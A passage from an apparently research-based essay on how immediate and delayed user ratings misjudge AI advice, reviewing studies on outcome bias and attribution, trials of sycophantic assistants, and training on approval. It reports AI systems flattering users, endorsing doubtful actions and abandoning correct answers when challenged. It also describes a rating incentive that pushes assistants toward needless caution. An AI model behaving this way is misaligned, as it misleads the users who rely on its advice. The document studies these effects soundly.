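Advice works the same way, since users see how a plan turns out only if they act on it. If an assistant encourages everything, a user therefore mostly learns how often the plans she tries succeed. If she asks about small matters that usually turn out fine, such as requesting a day off or inviting a cousin to lunch, she will find its encouragement reliable. She may then trust its encouragement to start a catering business, which is much less likely to succeed.

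Someone who is encouraged to resign and start a business will work long hours, borrow from relatives and cut her own pay to make it succeed. If it survives, the advice looks right. The encouragement may have helped, because trying harder can improve her chances. But if she credits it with the whole result, she ignores what the same effort could have earned in her old job or in a business she started at weekends.

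Memory adds to the problem. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people remembered results as counts rather than rates. Turning a count into a rate requires noticing the times the event did not happen, which people tend to overlook. A user may remember that three plans the assistant backed worked, but not how many plans it backed in total.

People could test their own judgement by sometimes deliberately acting against it. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and serves them better. The good service brings good tips, which seem to confirm his prediction. He could test it by giving poor service to some customers he expects to be generous and good service to some of the others, but if his judgement is sound, the test will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood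 this would run the test. The bookkeeper's equivalent would be to toss a coin to decide whether to resign, but this kind of test is sensible only for small, frequent decisions.

People can also learn the wrong lesson because of when they ask for advice. Clients tend to seek out decision analysts, who help people choose by formal methods, when things are going badly. Unusually bad spells tend to ease whatever anyone does, so comparing the client's situation before and after will make the analyst's help look more effective than it was. Similarly, a user might ask an assistant at the end of her worst week of the year whether to confront her manager. If she does and the next month is better, she may credit the advice with an improvement that would have come anyway.

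### Kind and wicked settings

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe more generally when people learn well from experience. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects results to the judgements behind them. In a wicked one, it is poor, misleading or missing. Their example is a New York physician of the early 20th century who was known for predicting typhoid before anyone else could, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because his hands were spreading the disease from patient to patient.

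Their framework separates the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which she uses what she learned. The question is how far the information in the two settings matches. Where the match is exact, or differs only through random error, the environment is kind. It becomes wicked when something systematic separates the two, and several of the types they describe fit advice closely:

- Part of the data is missing, as with rejected applicants and dropped plans.
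- The cases have changed without the person noticing, as when a user goes from asking about lunch invitations to asking about her livelihood.
- The person's own action has changed the results, as with the physician, the mentors and the bookkeeper's long hours.
- The thing she judges by has no connection with the result, as when she takes a confident tone for knowledge.

The invoice script from the first section belongs in a kind environment.

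By collecting more late ratings, a company could reduce the effect of random mismatch, but not of systematic mismatch. Across ten thousand users, chance events such as rent increases and lucky breaks roughly cancel out, and plans that were poor from the start should show worse average results. However many users respond, though, the ratings can't include the results of plans that nobody carried out. Hogarth and colleagues note that a kind environment with a lot of random error can be harder to predict than some wicked ones, so a small sample of late ratings might be nearly useless even without systematic mismatch.

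Late ratings may also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Hogarth and colleagues describe survivorship bias, in which people judge only by the cases that remain visible after failures disappear. For example, people may overestimate the chance of success in a new venture because they don't see the entrepreneurs who failed. The same could happen in a follow-up survey. Suppose 100 users go ahead with an endorsed plan, and it goes well for 40 and badly for 60. If 90% of the first group still use the product a year later but only half of the second group do, a survey of current users will reach 36 people whose plans went well and 30 whose plans went badly. The company would conclude that about 55% of the plans went well, when only 40% did.

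In the related "hot stove" effect, people avoid an option after one bad experience and so never learn whether that experience was typical. A user who once dropped a plan because an assistant warned against it, then saw a friend succeed with a similar plan, might stop asking for cautious advice. She would then have no chance to learn that the warnings were usually right.

Hogarth and colleagues argue that people project from what they have seen by default, and that correcting for what they have not seen takes self-scrutiny they may lack. Even in principle, it is often unclear how to correct for missing cases. Hogarth and colleagues therefore suggest changing the environment. In earlier work, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a random process one at a time instead of describing the odds. On problems that people usually get wrong, participants who learned this way gave quite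 accurate answers and were confident in them.

An assistant could do something similar by showing the bookkeeper how a hundred businesses like hers had fared, alongside a hundred that their owners had started at weekends. She would see the alternative before choosing, which a follow-up cannot offer. The method works only if the odds are realistic. A simulation based on the plans of surviving businesses would be vivid but misleading.

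### Regret and the option not taken

People's feelings about a decision change when they learn what the other option would have brought. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) asked people to choose between two gambles, sometimes showing them only the result of their choice and sometimes the results of both. Healthy participants reported emotions that depended on how their result compared with that of the rejected gamble, and over time they learned to make choices that avoided regret. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes, neither reported regret nor learned to anticipate it. This suggests that regret helps people learn, but participants could make the comparison that produces it only because the experimenters showed them both results.

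Expecting to see the result of the option they reject also influences what people choose. In *Consequences of Regret Aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) told participants which results they would see, then had them choose between a safer and a riskier gamble. Participants leaned towards the gamble whose result they expected to see whatever they chose. In most life decisions, if people can expect to see either result regardless of their choice, it is the result of carrying on as before. If the bookkeeper leaves, former colleagues can tell her what happened to the firm and to the woman who took over her desk, but if she stays, nobody can tell her how her catering business would have done.

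Einhorn and Hogarth cite the observation that people may feel less responsible for the effects of doing nothing than for those of a conscious choice. A user who stays put after a warning therefore has no result to regret and perhaps less sense of having decided anything, which makes it hard for her to credit the warning with preventing a disaster.

Over a longer period, though, people can come to imagine the option they rejected as more attractive. Gilovich and Medvec (1994) found in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long run. When asked about the biggest regrets of their lives, most people named something they had not done. If this applies to advice, a user who resigned on an assistant's encouragement may regret it six months later, while a user who stayed on its advice may wish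 ten years later that she had tried, though she has learned nothing new about how her business would have gone. Hindsight ratings can therefore favour caution or endorsement depending on when the company asks, and neither date is obviously the right one.

### Whom people credit and blame

The first section raised the possibility that users blame bad results on luck and so excuse the advice. Psychologists call the general pattern self-serving attribution, the tendency to explain successes by one's own qualities and failures by something else. Early evidence for it was weaker than its reputation suggests. Miller and Ross (1975), in *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, reviewed the experiments then available and found some support for the claim that people take credit for success, but only minimal evidence that they protect themselves by denying responsibility for failure.

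They also doubted that vanity was the cause. People usually expect to succeed, and it is reasonable to attribute an expected result to one's own efforts and an unexpected one to outside causes. On this account, an endorsement could make users more likely to blame circumstances when a decision fails, because users told to expect success would be more surprised by failure and look harder for an unusual event to explain it.

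Nearly thirty years later, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* and found an average effect of d = 0.96. People saw good events as more due to themselves, more lasting and more general in their effects than bad events, by almost a full standard deviation. An honors thesis by Coalson gives the 95% confidence interval as 0.89 to 1.02. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 75% of the time a randomly chosen explanation of a good event would point more to the person's own lasting qualities than a randomly chosen explanation of a bad event.

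The bias varied a great deal between groups.

| Samples | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.96 |
| United States | 1.05 |
| Other Western countries | 0.70 |
| Asia | 0.30 |
| People with anxiety | 0.46 |
| People with depression | 0.21 |

Children and older adults showed the largest effects. A company that collected hindsight ratings worldwide could find that the same failed advice scored differently across countries only because people explain failure differently. Depressed users, who may be especially likely to ask an assistant for personal guidance, might blame themselves more than others would. Teaching users about the bias also seems unlikely to help much, since Coalson cites a study in which people who had just learned about it rated themselves as less prone to it than the average person.

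This large effect does not show that people blame bad results on luck. It measures the gap between how people explain good and bad events, and that gap would be just as wide if they took enormous credit for success and a fair share of blame for failure. People can also blame outside causes other than luck. A bookkeeper who refuses to blame herself for a failed business can blame the landlord, the economy or the assistant that told her to go ahead. If she blames the assistant, self-serving attribution makes her later rating reflect the bad advice more strongly.

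People may blame an adviser when a decision turns out badly. Einhorn and Hogarth suggest that people may put effort into a judgement partly to protect themselves from accusations of irresponsibility, including their own, if things go wrong. Asking for advice can serve the same purpose, because it gives them someone else to blame. Experiments with advisers do not show such a simple pattern, however. *Other-Serving Bias in Advice-Taking* (Palmeira, Spassova and Keh, 2015) found that advisers got more credit for good results than blame for bad ones, which is the opposite of scapegoating. If this held for assistants, ratings given after users knew the outcome would be too favourable.

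People may be less forgiving of software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to choose between relying on a statistical model and relying on a human forecaster. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than others did in a human who made the same mistakes, even when the model was more accurate. In Hohenstein and Jung's *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), pairs of people talked through a messaging app, some of them with replies suggested by AI. When a conversation went badly, participants assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the other person.

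Both experiments suggest that people sometimes blame AI, but neither resembles a user's decision about her own life. Forecasters get a clear score for each prediction, which makes mistakes obvious, and the people in the messaging study were excusing their partner rather than themselves. Evidence from users of AI advice is more mixed. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, people regretted purchases they had made with an AI adviser's help, but shoppers can judge a purchase as soon as they see it. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, most users who had come to believe false things expressed no regret, and a user who still believes what the assistant told her has no reason to blame anyone.

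### When a rating follows the result

If harmed users do hold the adviser responsible, their ratings would reflect results, but people are poor at separating the quality of a decision from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and lengthen his life, but killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as better if they read that the patient survived than if they read that he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

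The participants also rated decision-makers as more competent, and were more willing to let them decide on their behalf, after a good result. Participants who were asked said they should not consider results, but they did anyway. In the cases about gambles, they rated the person's thinking as better when the option the person had rejected turned out badly. So a user who gave up her plan after a warning would probably think better of the adviser if she learned that the plan would have failed, as the last section assumed. If she learned that it would have succeeded, she would probably think worse of the warning, even if it was sensible at the time.

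Einhorn and Hogarth explain why people find it hard to stop judging decisions by their results. People have a lifetime of practice in learning from results, which are visible and often clear, whereas judging how well someone decided requires an accurate idea of the problem they faced. The habit is also partly sensible, because when a user cannot assess the reasoning behind an answer, a bad result is some evidence that the reasoning was bad. But it is hard to know how much evidence one result provides.

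Another invented example shows the advantages and drawbacks of late ratings. An assistant endorses both sound plans, which succeed 70% of the time, and unsound ones, which succeed 30% of the time. At first, 80% of users approve of the endorsement, whether their plan is sound or unsound. Later, a share b of the approving users whose plans failed blame the assistant and withdraw their approval. For simplicity, users who disapproved at first don't change their minds if their plans succeed.

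| Share who blame the assistant (b) | Approval, sound plans | Approval, unsound plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter | 74% | 66% |
| Three quarters | 62% | 38% |
| All | 56% | 24% |

If nobody blames the assistant for bad outcomes, delayed ratings are no more informative than immediate ones. As blame rises, the gap between ratings of sound and unsound plans widens, and with enough ratings a company could learn which kinds of plan its assistant should stop endorsing. But a lot of the blame is undeserved. If sound and unsound plans are equally common, 30% of the withdrawn approvals fall on sound advice that met bad luck, whatever the value of b. If nine endorsements in ten are sound, the figure is 79%. A single late thumbs-down is then weak evidence that the answer was bad, and the ratings are useful only as averages over many similar cases.

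The averages work only if users blame the assistant about equally for failed sound plans and failed unsound ones. Users might be more attached to their unsound plans, and so quicker to excuse them. If only 20% of users with failed unsound plans blamed the assistant, against 80% of users with failed sound ones, approval would end at 69% for the unsound plans and 61% for the sound ones, so the late signal would favor the unsound plans. With these success rates, this happens whenever blame for failed sound plans is more than 7/3 times as common as blame for failed unsound ones. The attribution studies neither establish nor rule out a difference that large, because they compare how people explain success and failure, not how they explain the failures of sound and unsound plans.

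Blame can also make an assistant too cautious. Suppose 65% of warned users approve of the warning, and none change their minds because they never see a result. If more than about 63% of disappointed users blame the assistant, endorsing a sound plan that succeeds 70% of the time earns a lower late rating than warning against it. A company that trained on those ratings would teach its assistant to talk people out of such plans. Doctors face a similar incentive if patients judge them by the operations that go wrong but not by the needed operations they didn't perform.

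It is still uncertain where real users fall in this range. In the example of the two advisers, the adviser who endorses everything keeps its lead unless more than 37.5% of the harmed users who had approved change their minds. Experiments on attribution and outcome bias don't measure that share, because they record how people explain events or score decisions on a scale, not how many withdraw approval they have already given. To measure it, a company would have to ask the same users again once they knew their results, including users it had warned and users who had stopped using the product.

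## Trials with users of AI advice, from one conversation to several weeks

A company that wants to know whether harmed users withdraw their approval has to ask them again later. To know who was harmed, it also has to see how similar people fared with different advice. Researchers can do both in a randomised trial, which assigns each person a version of an assistant by chance. Several teams have recently run such trials with thousands of people. They recorded what people thought of the answers, whether people said they had acted on them, and how people felt up to a month later, but not how anyone's decision turned out.

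### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how 2,405 people in the United States reacted to AI advice about a personal conflict. In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose four posts in which readers had blamed the poster but OpenAI's GPT-4o had defended the poster. Some participants read GPT-4o's defence. The others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to reach the readers' verdict, using the readers' arguments but keeping its usual style. One experiment also varied the reply's tone, from warm to machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person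 or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds of live chat discussing a real conflict from their past. The researchers kept to fairly mild conflicts, such as leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. According to the article's preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

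The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the endorsing version than with the disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, named source varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
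| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically significant. People also trusted the endorsing version more, by 6% to 9% in the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the endorsing one.

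In the imagined disputes, people rated two different answers to the same question, so these results are fairly direct evidence that they gave higher ratings to worse advice, as the thumbs ratings from Claude users had suggested they might. This assumes that the Reddit readers judged the disputes correctly.

The live chat is harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been in the wrong. The disapproving assistant criticised every user, presumably including some who didn't deserve it. If a woman's brother started their quarrel, making her more willing to apologise for it does not improve matters. Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that endorses everything with one that condemns everything, but did not test one that can tell which users are in the wrong.

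Even where an apology is due, willingness to apologise doesn't show how a decision turned out. Participants stated their intention a few minutes after reading or chatting, and Cheng and colleagues did not find out whether anyone in the live chat went on to apologise, how the other person responded, or whether the relationship was better for it a year later.

The size of the effect on judgement also depends on what the endorsing assistant is compared with. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant, and they report that people often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral assistant by generating an ordinary answer and then using a second call to the model to remove any remaining praise or validation. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation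 with an endorsing assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But some of the gap in the table may come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from endorsement making them surer.

The preference for the endorsing answer is modest. The confidence interval for rated quality in the live chat implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the endorsed group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a 59% preference for agreement would raise a model's agreement rate from 50% to about 86% at β = 5. The formula describes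 one rater comparing two answers, so it fits this case only loosely, but it suggests that a preference of this size could matter in training.

### What the 49% measures

The most quoted figure from the article by Cheng and colleagues is that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, although the wording literally describes a relative increase. If people endorsed 40 of 100 plans, a 49% relative increase would mean that the models endorsed about 60.

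The 49% figure combines two sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts, the human rate was 0%, because the researchers had picked only posts in which readers had condemned the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. That 51 must be a difference in percentage points, since no rate can be 51% higher than zero. Stanford's account of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, confirms that the 49% covers both sets, and 49 lies between 48 and 51, as a combined average should.

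The models endorsed the user in about 87% of the general requests, 48 percentage points above the human rate of about 39%. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, for which there was no human comparison.

GPT-4o sorted the answers into explicit endorsement, explicit rejection, implicit endorsement and neutral, and the 87% is the share of endorsements among the explicit answers only. For the median model, that left 885 of the 3,027 general requests. If 87% of those were endorsements, the model explicitly endorsed the user in about a quarter of all its answers. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other answers in various ways. Not every endorsement is a mistake, since many of the general requests may have described sensible plans. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not hold for current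 assistants.

### Whether users notice

In the live chat, participants' written impressions described the assistant as objective, fair or unbiased about equally often whether it had endorsed or condemned them, according to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. This is discouraging, because ratings would be less misleading if people recognised endorsement as flattery and discounted it. Stanford takes the finding to suggest that users could not tell when an assistant was being overly agreeable. That may go a little too far, because each participant used only one version and could not compare the two.

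The wording of the answers may help explain it. The models rarely told users outright that they were right, and usually used neutral, academic language. When one user described pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model replied that the actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The impression of objectivity also makes endorsement more persuasive. In the experiment that varied the named source, people who saw the adviser as more objective showed larger effects on their sense of being right and their willingness to make amends.

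Some users do notice. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Users there described several ways of catching the assistant out:

- They noticed stock praise, such as an answer that opened by calling an ordinary question brilliant.
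- They submitted work or ideas they knew to be poor. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed weak business logic on purpose, and it approved every time.
- They put the same question to another assistant, or looked it up elsewhere.
- They asked again with a different slant and saw the answer change to match.

These accounts show that people can detect sycophancy, but not how often they do. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts using 73 keywords related to sycophancy, so they found people who had already noticed it. Most of the methods also require effort, or knowledge that a person asking for advice may not have. The bookkeeper could submit a deliberately bad catering plan and see whether the assistant praised it. If it did, she would learn that its praise means little, but she still wouldn't know whether her real plan was any good.

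In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied tone, people's sense of being right depended on whether the reply took their side, and a warm, informal reply had no more effect than a neutral, machine-like one. Warmth, the easiest sign of endorsement to spot, may therefore be the least important. A user who tells an assistant to drop the compliments, as many people in the forum did, might get the same endorsement in a drier style and trust it more.

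Not all users mind sycophancy. From a rough count based on word lists, Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. Some people valued the reassurance in a period of distress, while others felt betrayed when they recognised the sycophancy. ChatGPT had convinced one user that a project would succeed, but the user gave it up after learning that the assistant tended to please people. That user changed their mind about the advice without seeing a result, and the project may have been a good one.

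### Whether people act on the advice

An endorsement can do harm only if it leads someone to act on it or to hold back from something better. In the example of the two advisers, everyone did as they were told. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, tested how realistic that is. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests.

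The researchers varied how strongly they instructed the model to be safe, how actionable its personal advice was, and whether it had information about the participant. They did not vary whether it endorsed what the participant wanted to do, so their trial can't show whether endorsement leads to worse decisions or has any effect.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered again. Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. The difference is 16 percentage points, which Luettgau and colleagues report as a 27% relative increase. People were least likely to follow career advice (65%) and most likely to follow health advice (73%). The researchers used a model to grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. They found no clear sign that people followed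 high-stakes advice less often, and the rate stayed above 60%.

These rates probably overstate the assistant's influence. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative. Someone who had already meant to see a doctor could truthfully say she had followed the advice to see one. Nearly 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice, which suggests that many of the reports concerned easy, welcome suggestions. The researchers would have needed a comparison group with the same problems and no advice to find out how many people changed what they did because of the assistant.

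Personal advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. The advice group scored slightly lower than the hobby group straight after the conversation, by 0.09, but by the follow-up the gap was 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 6% to 8% of participants in every group had become noticeably more depressed or anxious, regardless of what they had talked about.

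This is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it is weak evidence about harmful endorsement because a filter checked every message and replaced any it judged potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such message. General well-being also doesn't show how a decision turned out. Three weeks after asking for advice, the bookkeeper may have just resigned and feel relieved, before she has spent her savings or had any customers.

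At follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better, which is close to a hindsight rating. People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The researchers could not assign people to follow or ignore advice, and those who followed it might have felt better anyway because they were ready to make a change. The gap was also the same for personal problems as for hobbies, so the rating may partly measure how people feel about having done something.

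On the day they received the advice, participants rated how concrete, safe, and surprising it was and how valuable it was to themselves and others. They also said whether they intended to follow it. Only intention and surprise predicted whether they later reported following the advice. The value ratings may still matter indirectly, since people who value advice are presumably more likely to intend to follow it.

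Luettgau and colleagues also had a model grade the assistant's sycophancy, and found no evidence that the overall score predicted whether people followed the advice. The published numbers look misprinted. The estimate for sycophancy, 0.30, lies outside its own interval of −0.05 to 0.13, but would be near the middle of the interval printed for user engagement, −0.02 to 0.64. The effect of sycophancy was close to zero if the estimates were swapped, or fairly large with an interval that just includes zero if the intervals were swapped.

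When the researchers broke the sycophancy score into parts, flattery and validation-seeking were each associated with more advice-following. They ran this analysis after seeing the data, and it can't show whether either one caused users to follow the advice. Someone who badly wants to act might draw more encouragement from the assistant and would also be more likely to act.

### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

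Ibrahim and colleagues varied endorsement and followed people for three weeks. They recruited 1,400 US adults (1,364 were analysed) and assigned them to an endorsing assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their reasoning, or no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers designed the topics around actions "of questionable wisdom", such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

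Throughout, people with the endorsing assistant found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them and felt more understood than people with either of the other assistants. They also reported a stronger intention to act on the advice. Luettgau and colleagues had found that this kind of intention predicts whether people later say they followed the advice, so the endorsing assistant probably led to more action on these doubtful plans, though this inference combines two separate trials. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants about actions they had taken on the advice, but the main text of their article gives results only for intention. In a content analysis, the endorsing assistant's advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user than the other assistants' advice.

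By the end, participants with the endorsing assistant were less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to participants feeling almost as well understood by the endorsing assistant as by the people in their lives, which made those people seem less satisfying by comparison.

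Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing approval and a later measure moving in opposite directions. The company's ratings would have favoured the endorsing assistant in every session, while its users became a little less content with their friends and families. But the difference in contentment is small, the researchers preregistered the measure as exploratory, and they found no difference in mood or intellectual humility. Satisfaction with one's social life also does not show whether ending a particular friendship was a mistake.

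In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal situation with the endorsing assistant were more likely than those with the neutral one to feel they had talked it through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to be understood by a friend, partner or relative. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outside source of evidence keeps an adviser honest. If the assistant's agreement makes the bookkeeper less inclined to ask a friend who runs a café, it removes one of the few checks available to her before she resigns. The effects were small, and people's actual time with others did not fall over the three weeks.

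Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants chat briefly with all three assistants, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The endorsing assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. So people can see some difference when they compare the assistants side by side, and 45% preferred one that did not simply agree. A company might get a less biased signal by asking which answer gave better advice than by asking which assistant people want to keep talking to. That is a guess, however, since people in the three-week trial also rated the endorsing assistant as more helpful.

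### When the appeal wears off

If users tire of flattery, a company could correct its ratings by collecting them a few weeks later, without knowing how users' decisions turned out. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that users tired of a related trait. The researchers adjusted Meta's Llama model internally to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for example by joking, expressing feelings and disclosing things about itself. They had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

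In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the first kind and rose for the second. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect weakened over the weeks. After a month, they had made no measurable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies typically use in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run.

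Measuring later would have helped less if the measure had been return visits. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more likely to want AI companionship in future, though they enjoyed the conversations less. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. A company that tracked retention might count many of them as satisfied users.

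An assistant can seek a relationship without endorsing anyone's plans, so these results do not carry over directly to advice. They also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues, where the endorsing assistant's lead did not wear off in the same way over 12 conversations and people felt more understood by it as time went on. The two teams used different models and comparisons, so it is hard to say why. Perhaps people tire of a chatbot's jokes and personal stories sooner than of hearing that they are right. If so, a company can't rely on users getting bored to correct their ratings of endorsement.

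### What random assignment supplies

No one can observe how the bookkeeper would have done if she had spent those two years in her old job, but a trial can compare other people who received different advice. If people are randomly told "go ahead" or "wait", the two groups will be alike on average in savings, skill and luck. Rent increases and bad winters will affect both groups. A difference in later results that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the advice.

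Suppose a trial finds that a year later 40 of every 100 endorsed people are in good financial shape, compared with 55 of every 100 who were told to wait. If Y(go) is 1 when a person would be in good shape after an endorsement and 0 otherwise, and Y(wait) is the same for a warning, the trial has estimated two averages:

average of Y(go) − average of Y(wait) = 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15

Endorsement therefore left people worse off on average, and a company could act on that without asking anyone whom they blamed. But the trial can't show which people the endorsement harmed, because it records each person's outcome only with endorsement or only without it. Endorsement may have harmed 15 in 100 people and helped nobody, or it may have harmed 55 in 100, who would have done well only by waiting, and helped 40, who did well only because they went ahead. Both possibilities fit the data exactly. If the bookkeeper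 was in the endorsed group and her business failed, the trial can be used to estimate the odds for people like her, but not to determine whether the endorsement harmed her.

Trials also avoid some of the problems with follow-up surveys, because researchers pay participants and contact all of them, including those who would have stopped using the product. But people who discuss a problem for payment may take the advice less seriously than people who came with an urgent question of their own.

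A direct test of the claim about harmful endorsement would vary endorsement, wait until people had acted, and then record how their decisions turned out, but none of these trials did all three.

| | Varied endorsement | Contacted people weeks later | Recorded results of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
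| Kirk and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

Liang and colleagues came closer with their simulated shopping experiment. For larger decisions, such a trial would need many people. Suppose an endorsing assistant leads 20 more of every 100 people to go ahead than a cautious one does, and going ahead lowers their chance of a good result by 25 percentage points. The share of people with good results would then differ by only 5 points between the groups. If about half of people do well, researchers would need roughly 1,560 people in each group, all facing a similar decision, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The three-week trial had about 340 people in each group, discussing 16 different topics.

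Ethics also limits such trials. Cheng and colleagues kept to mild conflicts to spare their participants distress, and Luettgau and colleagues filtered out harmful messages. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers tell hundreds of people with eight months of savings to resign regardless of how good their plans are. Researchers could instead compare versions of an assistant that a company would be willing to release anyway. Those versions would differ less, so the trial would have to be larger. If the more agreeable version led only 5 more people in 100 to go ahead, the groups' outcomes would differ by 1.25 points, and each group would need about 25,000 people. A trial on an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could reach that size if enough of them were weighing the same kind of decision and would answer a survey a year later.

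## Training experiments: what models learn when immediate approval is the reward

Trials with users show how people respond to an assistant that already agrees with them, but not whether training on approval would produce such an assistant. Researchers test this by training a model on approval while separately measuring how good its answers are. Because quality is hard to measure, they have mostly studied tasks where they can check the answer, such as whether a program runs or whether a television has the feature a customer asked for. Several teams have used simulated people instead of real ones.

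### Paid raters and agreement

Much of this research began with paid raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a separate paper from the study of Claude conversations described earlier. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. An early version of Claude wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The companies had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers then examined whether that feedback rewarded agreement.

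"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked. The features predicted 71.3% of the crowd workers' choices in new pairs, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Its influence was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked.

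Training on such preferences had mixed effects. The researchers used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to flatter work the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training must also contribute.

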